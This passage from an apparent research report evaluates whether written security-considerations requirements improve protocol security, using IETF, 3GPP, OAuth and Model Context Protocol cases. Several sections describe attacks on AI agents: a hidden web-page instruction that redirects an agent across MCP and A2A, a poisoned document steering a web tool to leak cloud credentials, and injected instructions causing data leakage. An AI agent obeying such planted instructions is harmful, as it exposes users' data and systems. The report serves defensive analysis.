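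Specifications from other standards bodies would be the obvious control group. Whitaker and colleagues knew of no other body with a similar mandate, and they recommend that several adopt one, including the IEEE and 3GPP, which write standards for electronics and mobile networks. If they are right that these bodies had no such rule, counting the security text in their specifications from the same years would show how much of the growth would have happened without the requirement. Doty's *Reviewing for privacy in Internet and Web standard-setting* charts how often IETF and W3C documents mention "security", but its W3C data begin in 1995, too late to show what W3C documents were like before the requirement.

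### Keywords, paragraphs and labels

Topic coverage is a keyword count, so a section can score a point for authentication by stating that the protocol has none. Because the keywords come from the 2003 guidelines, authors who had read the guidelines would tend to use those words, which could raise scores without improving the analysis. A section about an attack discovered in 2015 might score nothing, although the researchers added some modern equivalents, such as HTTPS, to the keyword list. They also recommend updating the guidelines, which do not mention DNS hijacking, multi-factor authentication or attacks like Spectre, which exploits speculative execution in processors.

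The classifier is a bigger problem. It was right about 82% of the 1,014 usable hand-labelled paragraphs, but 793 of those were not about security, so a program that always answered "not security" would have been right about 78% of the time without finding any security text. The classifier found only about 124 of the 221 security paragraphs (56%). It also wrongly flagged about 86 others, so only 59% of the paragraphs it flagged were about security.

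There are two reasons to expect these errors to vary between periods. The classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of ordinary paragraphs, so a longer RFC would appear to contain more security text even if none had been added. Also, no RFC had a security considerations section before 1990, so the training data labelled every paragraph from those years as "not security", including any about passwords or encryption. The classifier therefore probably learned to recognise how people wrote about security later. Both biases would exaggerate the increase. They do not affect presence or section length, so those are the most trustworthy numbers in the study.

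The paper's labels for effect sizes are also generous. The researchers use a published scale on which a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium, 0.8 is large, 1.2 is very large and 2.0 is huge. They call effects of 0.37, 0.44 and 0.47 medium, and one of 1.89 huge. They may have rounded to the nearest label, but they also call the 0.69 for topic coverage medium, which would round to large. None of the effects they report for the guidelines reaches 0.5. The differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of documents even a small difference usually is.

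### Has the text changed since 2003?

Mark McFadden, a consultant, wanted the IETF to look at what authors were writing before it revised the guidelines. *Methodology for Researching Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden, 2019) proposed a survey of the sections published since 2003. It would record each section's length, its technical area, and whether it contained examples or only extended the section of an older RFC. People would then read the sections and sort them into types, such as "extensive" and "limited". Having people read them would have addressed the main weakness of automatic counts, which measure the length of an analysis but not its quality.

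The survey does not seem to have got far. *Analyzing Security Considerations* (Mills and McFadden, 2020), which presented the idea to internet researchers in August 2020, reported that nobody had yet carried out the full method. The draft on the method, *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections* (McFadden and Mills, 2020), was last revised that September and expired the following March without becoming an RFC.

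That draft contains one experiment. McFadden and Mills used two scripts to extract the sections from RFCs published between 2003 and 2019 and count the words in each year's batch. They checked whether the wording changed after major security incidents and found no significant difference. "Security", "message", "attack" and "information" were among the ten most common words in both 2004 and 2019.

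Listing the most common words is a crude way to track authors' concerns, because words like "security" and "attack" would top the list whatever those concerns were, and a new threat would first appear among the rare words. The 2019 list also includes "xmpp-grid", the name of one system, which suggests that a document or two can sway a whole year's list. Counting which older RFCs the sections cite was more promising. McFadden and Mills suggest that if many sections do little more than refer to the same document, some authors may be treating the requirement as a formality.

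Their result is compatible with the increase that Whitaker and colleagues found by comparing the years after 2003 with the decade before, because McFadden and Mills looked for changes within the later period. Sections may have improved around the time of the guidelines and then settled into a standard form. Whitaker and colleagues also found that the amount of security text in the sections levelled off at around 250 words. We would expect much the same pattern if authors followed guidelines that stayed the same for two decades.

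Averages also hide how much RFCs differ from each other. In *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation through Various Analyses & Inferences*, a study for the security consultancy NCC Group, Lewis (2021) used a graph database to explore how almost 8,900 RFCs relate to one another. He judged that their security requirements had arguably been inconsistent, and suggested that this might help explain how vulnerabilities arise in protocols and in the software that implements them.

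More recent studies mostly look for particular rules in the specifications instead of counting words. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) checked whether existing software followed the recommendations in the security considerations sections for QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic. It had to simplify a few of the criteria, but it could check them only because the sections contained specific advice. None of Whitaker and colleagues' six measures would distinguish such a section from an equally long one full of generalities.

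Some problems appear only when documents are read together. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 41 RFCs on DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's directory of names, and identified 52 places where a clause in one RFC constrains something that another defines. Even if each of those RFCs had an excellent security considerations section, there could still be gaps in how they work together.

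*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) traces software vulnerabilities to vague or inconsistent wording in the RFCs for RPKI, a system of certificates that helps networks check who may announce a route. Its reviewers praised the method but asked whether the wording had caused the differences between programs or whether developers had made different choices.

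## Did it make protocols more secure?

Nobody has shown that the IETF's requirement made protocols more secure, and it is hard to design a study that could. Counting the vulnerabilities in protocols with good and bad security considerations sections would be misleading, because people spend more time attacking widely used protocols. If one home heating protocol has three known flaws and is used in a few thousand homes, and another has thirty and is used in ten million, the difference may only reflect how much more time researchers and burglars have spent attacking the second.

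Vulnerability counts also mix design mistakes with programming mistakes. Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers, was a programming mistake in how OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, implemented the "heartbeat" extension to TLS. The extension's RFC stated that it introduced no new security considerations, but it also required software to discard any message that gave too large a length for its contents. OpenSSL's programmers had left out that check.

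Authors also tend to write more about security when their protocol is more exposed to attack. Protocols with long security sections could therefore have more vulnerabilities, even if writing those sections helps prevent them.

Whitaker and colleagues considered testing the effect on products and concluded that it would be "very difficult (if not impossible)" to do this satisfactorily. They would have wanted rates of design flaws, programming flaws and configuration errors for each standard, which are hard to get. They also point out that secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems had existed for years but were used very little, so even a well-designed standard may protect few people. The remaining evidence is individual cases, which can show how a written analysis helps or fails but not how often it does either.

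### A wrong answer in the compulsory section

RFC 8342, *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, 2018), describes how network equipment should store its settings. The architecture keeps the configuration an operator has requested and the equipment's actual state in separate stores, called "datastores". According to the RFC's security considerations section, the architecture has "no security impact on the Internet". This is the 115-word section that Whitaker and colleagues examined separately, and it covered none of their ten topics.

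Dixit, Doupé and colleagues disputed that claim in *AIM-SDN* (2018). They tested OpenDaylight and ONOS, two widely used controllers, programs that manage all the switches in a network from one place. An application might ask a controller to let two computers communicate for 25 seconds. The controller saves this rule in its configuration datastore and passes it to a switch. After 25 seconds the switch drops the rule, but the architecture does not specify which component should delete the saved copy, and in practice the copy stayed in the datastore.

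In tests by Dixit and colleagues, rules piled up until services began to fail, and OpenDaylight crashed completely at 60,000 rules. When a switch reconnected after losing its connection, the controller also reinstalled expired rules with their full time limits, which allowed traffic that should have stopped. The vendors confirmed the flaws, three of which received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The researchers traced some of the flaws to the design itself and found that vendors could not fix these without a large loss of performance.

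The IETF had reviewed the draft by Bjorklund, Watsen and colleagues (2018) before publishing it. According to the IETF's public record, Kathleen Moriarty, a security area director, voted "Discuss" on 10 January 2018. She asked why the usual advice on secure connections did not apply, and whether information about the origin of a setting needed protection from tampering. She withdrew the vote a day later, after the authors had explained and agreed to adjust the text. The same day, the Security Directorate's reviewer rated the draft "Ready". The comments from Eric Rescorla, another steering group member and a co-author of RFC 3552, were about definitions. Moriarty had noticed that the security text was thin, but no steering group member asked in the recorded comments who deletes expired rules.

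A better section might not have protected these controllers. In December 2017 the person shepherding the draft through the IETF wrote that it was unclear when vendors would implement it, and Dixit and colleagues published their attacks only ten months later. The controllers had probably inherited the weakness from earlier versions of the datastore idea. The controllers' developers were also partly to blame, because they had set no limit on how fast an application could add rules. The case does show that a compulsory section, a specialist reviewer and a blocking vote can all fail on the same document. It doesn't show how common this is, since Whitaker and colleagues picked the RFC because it was already known to be vulnerable.

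### Security goals spread over 722 pages

3GPP, the mobile phone standards body, seems to have had no such rule. One of its most important protocols is 5G AKA, which a phone and a network use to prove their identities and agree on an encryption key. It involves the phone, the customer's own carrier (the "home network"), and the operator of the nearest mast (the "serving network"), which may be a foreign company when the customer is travelling.

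In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Radomirović and colleagues described the protocol and its security goals mathematically, then used a program called Tamarin to search for attacks. They first had to work out what the goals were by interpreting 722 pages across four documents. The standard omitted some goals they considered basic, such as requiring the phone and the serving network to agree on the key they were about to use. *It Takes a Village* (2025), an account of this work, adds that the researchers could consult 5G specialists, including people involved in the standard.

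They also found a problem that 3GPP had introduced only a few months earlier. In version 0.7.1 of the standard, the home network sent the customer's identity to the serving network with the authentication challenge. In version 0.8.0, published in March 2018, the home network withheld the identity until the phone had responded. As far as the researchers could tell, 3GPP made this change to stop dishonest serving networks from learning the identities of customers who were not present.

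It was a sensible change, but the key and the identity now arrived in separate messages. If two phones connected at once, the serving network could match one customer's key with the other's identity, which an attacker could use to bill their calls to somebody else. The protocol was safe only if the connection between the two networks kept each session's messages together, and the standard did not state this requirement. Basin and colleagues recommended either adding it to the standard or making a small change to one message. They thought networks probably needed to keep the messages together anyway for reliability, so the attack may never have worked in practice.

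RFC 3552 requires authors to list what a protocol needs from the layers beneath it. A 3GPP author who had done this might have noticed that version 0.8.0 added a new need, but might also have copied the old list without thinking. Whitaker and colleagues cite 5G as a reason for 3GPP to make security considerations sections compulsory. The case supports stating security goals in one place, because researchers had to work hard to recover them. But 3GPP already had plenty of text about security, so a rule that produced more of it would not have helped by itself.

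Another weakness came from an assumption that 3GPP had partly written down. Its privacy requirements covered only passive attackers. An active attacker can record a challenge meant for one phone and later replay it to the phones nearby. The original phone responds with a different error from the others, so the attacker can tell whether a particular person is present. Researchers had described a variant of this attack for 3G. The written assumption at least made the gap easy to find, and Basin and colleagues criticised it directly.

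### Analysing TLS 1.3 before publication

Basin and colleagues published their analysis in June 2018, the same month 3GPP issued the final version of the 5G security specification. Researchers started analyzing TLS 1.3, the current version of TLS, while the IETF was still changing the design.

In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe also used Tamarin to model the tenth draft, then added a proposed feature that let a client prove its identity after the connection had begun. They found that an attacker could impersonate the client because, as with 5G, the protocol did not tie its messages closely enough to their context. The working group changed the design in the next draft, more than two years before it published TLS 1.3 as RFC 8446 in August 2018.

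The researchers and the working group that welcomed them deserve most of the credit, and the requirement to include a security section deserves much less. Most protocols will not attract this kind of attention. Basin and colleagues needed several person-months for the 5G AKA proof strategies alone. But a formal analysis cannot start until somebody has stated exactly what the attacker can do and what the protocol should guarantee, so a clear written threat model would save some of that work.

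Formal proofs are limited by their assumptions, as written threat models are. In 2019 Drucker and Gueron described the "Selfie" attack on TLS 1.3, in which a device that shares a secret key with another device is tricked into connecting to itself. The existing security proofs did not cover this case.

### DNSSEC and the late threat analysis

The IETF designed DNSSEC without first recording which attacks its digital signatures were supposed to stop. A design team met in Houston in November 1993 and decided that the data was public, so secrecy was out of scope. The team asked for a way to check that nobody had altered an answer and a way to check where the answer came from. Atkins and Austein (2004) wrote down the threats almost eleven years later, in *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*. They called this order "cart-before-the-horse" and complained that it made it difficult to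 judge whether DNSSEC met its goals.

Atkins and Austein still concluded that DNSSEC solved real problems and was worth deploying. It defended well against forged answers, whether the attacker intercepted a request or guessed enough about it to reply first. But it did nothing against denial of service, and could make it worse. Signatures make replies longer, so an attacker who tricks a server into sending its replies to a victim can flood the victim with more data. The computers that check signatures also have more work to do.

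This counts somewhat against the idea that a design needs a written threat model from the start. The designers may have managed without one because specialists already knew the main attacks. Bellovin had described them in a paper he wrote in 1990 but did not publish until 1995. A newcomer in 1993 would have found it much harder to work out what the signatures were for.

Documenting a threat also did not guarantee that it would be fixed. In a 2004 RFC, Atkins and Austein warned that ordinary DNS was only weakly protected against attackers who guess the values needed to forge a reply. Each request carries an identification number with 65,536 possible values, and many computers sent their requests from a fixed port (a numbered channel for network traffic), so an attacker had little else to guess. In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how to exploit this weakness quickly and reliably,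 and software vendors rushed out a coordinated update that made the port unpredictable.

### OAuth from 2011 to 2026

Of these cases, OAuth has the most thorough written threat model and is the most relevant to agents, because MCP uses it. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. For example, someone who wants to print photos can go from the printing site to the photo service, log in there and approve the request. The photo service's authorization server then sends the browser back to the printing site with a short-lived code, which the site exchanges for a token that gives access to the photos.

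The main events were:

- **February 2011:** Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2011) posted the first draft of a threat model for OAuth 2.0.
- **January 2013:** The IETF published it as RFC 6819, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013). It runs to about 70 pages and describes fifty named threats.
- **January 2016:** Fett, Küsters and Schmitz released *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, which described the "mix-up" attack.
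- **March 2022:** The IETF published a repair as RFC 9207, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, 2022).
- **March 2025:** MCP added authorization based on OAuth.
- **July 2026:** MCP adopted the check from RFC 9207 through a proposal numbered SEP-2468.

A mix-up attack exploits a client that works with more than one authorization server. Janssen's *Authorization Server Issuer Identification (RFC 9207)*, part of the documentation for a login server, explains that the client accepts a response from a different server than the one it meant to use. Suppose that the printing site supports two photo services, one honest and one run by a crook:

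1. A user starts to log in, and the site records that she is using the crook's service. She may have chosen it herself, or the attacker may have altered her request.
2. The crook's server redirects her browser to the honest service's login page.
3. She logs in and approves, and the honest service sends a code back to the printing site.
4. The site still believes that it is dealing with the crook's service, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token.
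5. The crook now has a code for her account at the honest service and can try to use it to reach her photos.

RFC 6819 covers several similar attacks, including a counterfeit authorization server that tries to collect tokens. It assumes that the client knows the real server's address in advance, so the attacker would have to impersonate that server, and the client could prevent this by checking the server's certificate. In a mix-up attack, however, the attacker's server has its own valid certificate and does not impersonate anyone, so the check succeeds. RFC 6819 also assumes that any two of the three parties to an OAuth exchange might conspire against the third, so it considers a dishonest authorization server, but not one operating alongside an honest one.

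The threat model explicitly covers clients tied to a particular deployment and excludes those that find their servers while running, such as a mail program that can fetch contacts from any provider, so readers could tell where the analysis stopped. This exclusion does not fully explain why the threat model missed the mix-up attack, which can also affect a client with two fixed servers.

An MCP client closely resembles that excluded mail program. A single client may connect to several MCP servers, each with a different authorization server (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). Anyone who planned to rely on RFC 6819 for MCP could have learned from its seventh page that it did not cover their situation.

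To fix this, the authorization server adds one parameter, `iss`, which identifies the server, to the response that carries the code. The printing site would find that `iss` identified the honest service, which did not match its own record, and stop. The parameter is unsigned, so an attacker who could alter the response could change it. WorkOS, which sells login software, explains that this does not matter here because such an attacker could already read the code and would not need a mix-up attack.

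There is little sign that RFC 6819 sped up the repair. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz found the attack with their own mathematical model, and the repair took another six years, even though a draft from early 2016 had proposed sending the same kind of identifier. RFC 6819 may have made the problem easier to explain. RFC 9700, the IETF's 2025 update to its OAuth security guidance, says that OAuth was originally designed on the assumption that clients would know their servers' addresses in advance, and that newer uses had broken this assumption. RFC 6819 had stated much the same assumption twelve years earlier.

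MCP needed only a small change to benefit from this work. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the `iss` check among the minor changes in the July 2026 version, and Tabata stresses that none of that version's authorization changes involved fundamentally new concepts. The protection is still incomplete. Clients MUST check `iss` if it is present, but the requirement for authorization servers to send it is only a SHOULD, so a client has nothing to compare when an honest server leaves it out. According to WorkOS, many OAuth client libraries still do not check the parameter by default, and it does not help with exchanges that bypass the browser.

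### How many threats do people find?

Lodderstedt and colleagues knew OAuth very well and still missed an important attack. Experiments on threat modelling suggest this is normal. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), 57 master's students in computer science analysed a system with STRIDE, the checklist that W3C's guide also suggests, and found just under two valid threats per hour.

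The researchers measured precision, the share of reported threats that were real, and recall, the share of real threats that the students reported. Precision was about 81% and recall about 36%. For a system with 50 real threats, the students would list about 22 threats, of which 18 would be real, and miss the other 32 real ones. Experienced engineers would presumably do better than students. But if the pattern holds for them, a reader can mostly trust the threats listed in a written threat model but can't assume that the list is complete.

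The study had no comparison group that worked without STRIDE, so we can't know how many threats the students would have found anyway. *Two Architectural Threat Analysis Techniques Compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment, but both groups used a version of STRIDE. Neither study followed a product to see whether finding threats led to fewer successful attacks.

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring outcomes in *The Battle for New York*, a study of the city's cyber defence agency. They taught threat modelling to 25 employees, and 20 of them were still using it regularly a month later. Within 120 days, defences the participants designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. The staff had also dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers. This study had no control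 group either, so some of these improvements might have happened without the training. Unlike protocol authors, the employees also ran the systems they were analysing and could change them as soon as they found a problem.

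## What do agent conventions say about security now?

Every proposed change to MCP must include some discussion of security, and parts of the MCP specification contain detailed, binding security rules. Most of those rules protect logins and access tokens. MCP's official documents offer much less against prompt injection and tool poisoning.

### What a proposal has to contain

The template in the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* has a Security Implications section, which authors must fill in even if there are no implications. The guidelines don't list attacks that an author has to consider, as RFC 3552 does, and they don't require authors to discuss residual risk.

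Suppose someone proposes the feature that lets a server store a user's answers between requests. The author needs a working group to sponsor the proposal and a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, who have the final say, then consider it at one of their meetings, held every two weeks. Their criteria are a working prototype, a clear benefit to MCP's users, community support and consensus, and fit with the project's roadmap and design principles.

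The guidelines do not make security a separate criterion for accepting a proposal. Maintainers could still reject a dangerous proposal, but nobody has to show them that someone with security expertise has read it. The guidelines allow maintainers to reject a proposal for weak motivation alone, but have no equivalent rule for a weak security analysis. They also require much better evidence that a feature works than that it is safe, since a prototype must be more than pseudocode while the security section can just say "none".

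Once a proposal is final, it becomes a fixed record of the design, including its security section. If someone later discovers a new attack on the stored answers, the warning has to go somewhere else, such as the specification or a new SEP. Jones complained about a similar problem at W3C.

### Two final proposals

SEP-2484, the Model Context Protocol proposal that made conformance tests compulsory, has a security section that begins "None directly." The section adds that tests of login flows and input validation could catch bugs that return, but that the proposal requires no security tests beyond those that a SEP's own rules call for. That is a fair answer for a procedural change, although SEP-2484 does affect which security rules get tested.

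*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (SEP-2567; Alexander, 2026) removed sessions from MCP. Previously, a shopping server could remember a basket for as long as the session lasted. Now it can offer a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in each later request.

Identifiers like this end up in chat logs, copied text and instructions to other agents, so a stranger might get hold of one. Alexander's advice depends on the server:

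- **With logins:** the server should check the identifier together with the caller's identity on every call. Google Docs works this way, since a person who finds a document's address still needs permission to open it.
- **Without logins:** the identifier is the only thing the server can check. It should contain at least 128 bits of randomness and expire after a limited time. Anyone who obtains it before then can use the basket.

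This covers most of a small threat model, including the residual risk. The SEP guidelines recommend the proposal as a worked example, so other authors may copy its approach. But Alexander states that none of this guidance is normative, so a server can ignore it and still comply with MCP.

The Model Context Protocol's Security Best Practices page is stricter. It says servers MUST NOT treat possession of an identifier as authentication and SHOULD tie each identifier to a user, but it doesn't explain how a server without logins could do the latter.

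### What the conformance tests can check

SEP-2484 applies to standards-track proposals that change observable behaviour, mostly the messages that programs exchange. Before such a proposal can become final, somebody must list every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in its specification section. Each rule needs a test or a documented reason for not having one. A program that breaks a MUST fails the test, while one that breaks a SHOULD only gets a warning.

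A proposal might require a client to name the server for which it wants an access token. A test program can check the client's request for that name. The proposal might also require an application to show the user the exact command that will run when they install a local server. Because the command is shown on the user's screen, the author can mark this second rule as impossible to observe in the protocol, and no test is needed.

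A proposal that contains only rules of the second kind is entirely exempt. SEP-2484 also lists security advice about hardening an implementation as an example of an exempt change. The exemption makes sense for a test suite that inspects messages, but many protections against a poisoned tool would be inside the application, where the suite can't check them.

The proposal does try to prevent abuse of the exclusions. If a SEP has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, its sponsor should ask whether the rules are really so hard to test. But the sponsor also decides what counts as a rule, and proposals that became final before SEP-2484 took effect need no tests.

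A more basic limit, which no test suite could remove, is that the list starts from the rules the author wrote. If whoever wrote the storage feature never thought about one user reading another's answers, there will be no rule against it, and the list will still look complete.

### Binding rules in the specification

The authorization rules are the most detailed part of the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) security text. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses MUST or MUST NOT nearly thirty times.

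Several of these rules keep a token for one server from working at another. Suppose an agent uses a calendar server and a payroll server. When the client requests a token, it MUST specify which server the token is for, and each server MUST reject tokens meant for other servers. Someone who steals the calendar token then can't use it to read salaries. The calendar server also MUST NOT pass the client's token to another service it uses.

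Other rules protect the short-lived code that a client exchanges for a token. In a technique called PKCE, the client makes up a secret and sends a scrambled version of it with the login request. It reveals the secret only when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts the code alone can't redeem it. If an authorization server does not advertise support for PKCE, the client MUST refuse to continue.

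The specification also has binding rules about tools. The March 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required servers to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit how often clients call tools, and sanitise outputs. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) still required input validation. These rules are so broad that a developer who reads that a server must "sanitize tool outputs" may not realise that this could include looking for sentences aimed at a language model.

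Model Context Protocol's overview, in text prepared for the July 2026 version, says that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the same page makes such words binding only when they appear in all capitals, and this "must" is lowercase, so one of the main protections for users is not a binding rule. The overview also tells developers to distrust descriptions of tools unless they come from a trusted server. It doesn't explain how a server becomes trusted, which matters to a user who installs a weather tool from an unfamiliar company.

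| MCP document | Overview | Authorization security page | Security Best Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Text prepared for July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | Updated for the July 2026 version |
| Attackers | No specific attacker | Token thieves, hostile authorization servers, authors of false redirect addresses | Hostile clients, MCP servers and authorization servers; distributors of malicious local servers |
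| Trust boundaries | Trusted and untrusted servers, undefined | Each token is valid for one server | Several, including between an MCP server and the services behind it |
| Binding rules | Consent rules in lower case; general advice as SHOULD | Nearly thirty uses of MUST or MUST NOT | Many uses of MUST, on a page filed under tutorials |
| Residual risk | MCP cannot enforce the principles | A local program may still impersonate a legitimate client | The mix-up defence fails if an honest server omits `iss` |
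| Outside review | None named | None named | Liaison with outside security bodies |

None of the three columns amounts to a full threat model, and a reader who combined them would still have to work out the assets and most of the trust assumptions. The tutorials entry also matters because SEP-2484 traces rules in a proposal's specification section, so it would not produce a test for a MUST that appears only in a tutorial.

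### The Security Best Practices page

This page is the closest that MCP comes to a published list of threats. For most attacks it describes how the attack works and how to prevent it, and some entries are very precise. The "confused deputy" entry concerns an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service, such as an online calendar, and uses a single identity for all of them:

1. A user connects through the MCP server and approves access to the calendar. The calendar's login system leaves a cookie in her browser to remember this.
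2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. She clicks on it. The calendar's login system recognises the MCP server's identity, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The MCP server sends its authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now act as the user.

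The page lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work, so a developer can check whether a particular server is exposed. It then requires the MCP server to get the user's consent for each client separately before contacting the calendar. Most reviewers would consider this a useful security analysis.

The range of attacks is narrower. Eight of the page's eleven headings concern logins, tokens or the web addresses that programs use to set them up. The other three cover stolen state identifiers, malicious local servers, and a way to use a flaw in a web page to take control of a user's computer. The page has no entry for prompt injection or tool poisoning.

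MCP's maintainers do discuss prompt injection elsewhere. In a March 2026 blog post about tool annotations (labels that describe how a tool behaves), Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data. It added that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk has to be judged for the whole session rather than one server at a time. A tool that reads private files may be harmless until the user adds another that can send messages. This is good threat analysis, but developers who rely on the specification and the best practices page could easily miss it.

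### The Security Interest Group

MCP's Security Interest Group could bring these pieces together. Anyone can join it. It holds a monthly call, assesses new threats and security-related proposals, and passes work to the group responsible. It also writes and reviews entries for the Security Best Practices page, in contact with the generative AI project of OWASP (a software security nonprofit) and the Coalition for Secure AI.

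According to Model Context Protocol, the group's remit includes "developing and maintaining a shared, layered view of MCP attack surfaces". The view should cover how servers prove their identity, who may call them, how they behave while running, where defences can be applied, and what records remain afterwards. It is meant to give individual proposals a common frame of reference. The group's page does not link to a finished version, so someone writing a new SEP would not find a shared threat model there.

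The remit includes some of the right problems. One is the "rugpull" problem of whether to treat a change to a tool the user has already approved as an ordinary new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security incident. The item's wording suggests that MCP has not settled this.

The security interest group has limited influence over proposals. Under the SEP guidelines, an interest group can help an author frame a problem, but sponsors come from a working group or, in exceptional cases, the Core Maintainers. The guidelines don't require authors to consult the security group, and they give it no vote. IETF security reviewers can't block a document either, but they see every one.

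### The NSA's assessment

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which concludes that the protocol spread faster than its security model developed. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols, whose loose designs gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely.

Many of its criticisms concern matters that MCP leaves optional. Many developers leave out authentication, for example. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval. The specification gives basic guidance on logging but leaves the details to developers, and some log nothing, which makes it hard to work out afterwards what an agent did.

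The November 2025 version of the core specification, which the NSA cites, set some requirements for managing tokens over their lifetime, so the NSA overstates its complaint when it writes that there are none. According to Model Context Protocol, servers MUST reject expired tokens, and authorization servers MUST rotate, or replace, the refresh tokens of public clients. Refresh tokens are longer-lived credentials used to obtain new access tokens, and public clients are apps that cannot keep a secret. The NSA makes a stronger point when it notes that authorization as a whole was optional.

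The July 2026 version also made the NSA's warning about session hijacking outdated by replacing sessions with state identifiers. As Alexander recognised, some of the danger now lies in those identifiers.

Much of the NSA's advice is for organisations that use MCP. It recommends that they run tools in restricted environments, log every call, scan their networks for unauthorised MCP servers, and define for themselves the trust boundaries between agents, models, plugins and users. A published threat model could save them some of this work, but not all of it, because a server on someone's laptop has different trust boundaries from one shared by a whole hospital. An appendix to the Coalition for Secure AI's MCP security paper (2026) addresses this by treating deployment patterns separately, starting with one in which everything runs locally.

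### Does MCP have binding security requirements?

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, claims that it has none. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026. It has no formal standing at the IETF and was due to expire on 3 December.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The November 2025 version, which was in force when Syed wrote, required clients to use PKCE, servers to check that tokens were meant for them, and authorization endpoints to use encrypted connections. It also required servers to validate tool inputs, whether or not they used logins.

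The authorization rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorization, which WorkOS describes as still optional in the July 2026 version. A developer could therefore put a server on the internet with no login and break none of the rules about tokens. Local servers that communicate with the application directly, without a network connection, SHOULD NOT follow the authorization rules and should instead take their credentials from the environment in which they run.

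Syed's draft also covers attacks that MCP's own pages neglect, including some forms of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. For example, if an agent has a tool for reading web pages, a poisoned document could get the model to "read" an internal address where a cloud provider supplies credentials, and the tool would return them. The Security Best Practices page discusses this kind of attack at length, but only for addresses that programs fetch while setting up a login. Syed's draft extends the protection to ordinary tools. It would require a server to check the address at the moment of connection, because an attacker can make a domain name point somewhere harmless during an earlier check and then change it.

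The evidence that this happens comes from public bug reports about two projects, MCP's own collection of servers and Microsoft's browser automation server. Syed also built a scanner to detect such flaws, but tested it only on purpose-built examples and left testing on real deployments to future work.

The draft states MCP's trust assumptions more directly than MCP's overview does. The host trusts the server to limit what its tools do, and the server trusts that its inputs come from an authorised host that has vetted them. Syed thinks both assumptions often fail, the second because anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence those inputs.

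The draft was also out of date within weeks. It would forbid servers from processing tool calls before the opening handshake is complete. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) had already proposed removing the handshake, mainly so that operators could spread requests across many machines, and the July version removed it. A server that strictly followed Syed's rule would now wait for a message that current clients never send.

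### AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and A2A

The project page for the AGENTS.md format, Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*, shows a "health score" of 76, labelled "Good", which takes account of contributors, development, popularity and security. The score describes the project that maintains the format, so it doesn't show whether the AGENTS.md file in a particular repository contains a hostile instruction.

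Outsiders have started to analyse Agent Skills. Cano Gabarda's *Agent Skills* (2026) examined threats and controls for the software company Red Hat less than five months after Anthropic released the format. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed in April with a classification of threats. MCP has also adopted an extension that lets agents find and load skills through the protocol. Extensions go through the same review as other SEPs, so skills, which began as instructions in a folder, now fall partly under a process that requires a security heading.

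Some of A2A's risk arises when agents use it together with another convention. Syed describes one such attack, called "protocol pivoting". A travel agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, which makes it use an MCP tool on an internal system. It then delegates a task over A2A to a booking agent, which trusts the request because it trusts the travel agent. The booking agent then negotiates with an outside supplier in the travel agent's name. Syed presents this as something to analyze further and reports no test of it. If it works as described, separate threat models for MCP and A2A could each look complete and still omit it, because each would stop where agents switch from one protocol to the other. The published scope of MCP's Security Interest Group covers MCP's attack surfaces and does not mention A2A.

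## Would a written threat model have prevented known failures?

A written threat model would probably have prevented some known failures of agent conventions, mainly those where developers did not realise a setting could run code. It would have helped less with products whose makers knew about the danger but defended against it badly.

Three questions help separate these cases: whether anyone had written down the assumption that failed, whether a competent author would have foreseen the attack, and whether writing down the assumption would have changed the design or the products other people built on it. The main test case is an April 2026 dispute about how MCP starts a server on the user's own machine.

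### Starting a local server

When an MCP server runs on the same machine as the client, the two can communicate over stdio (standard input/output), the channels through which programs read and write text. The client starts the server with a command such as `python myapp.py`, which usually comes from a configuration file. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers build into their products, include a function that runs this command.

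This is unremarkable on a laptop, because the person who writes the configuration could type the same command into a terminal. But suppose a company offers a research assistant as a website, with a settings page where visitors can connect their own MCP servers. Visitors enter a command on that page, and the website passes whatever they type to the SDK. Any visitor can then run programs on the company's server and reach whatever the website can reach, including its databases and stored passwords.

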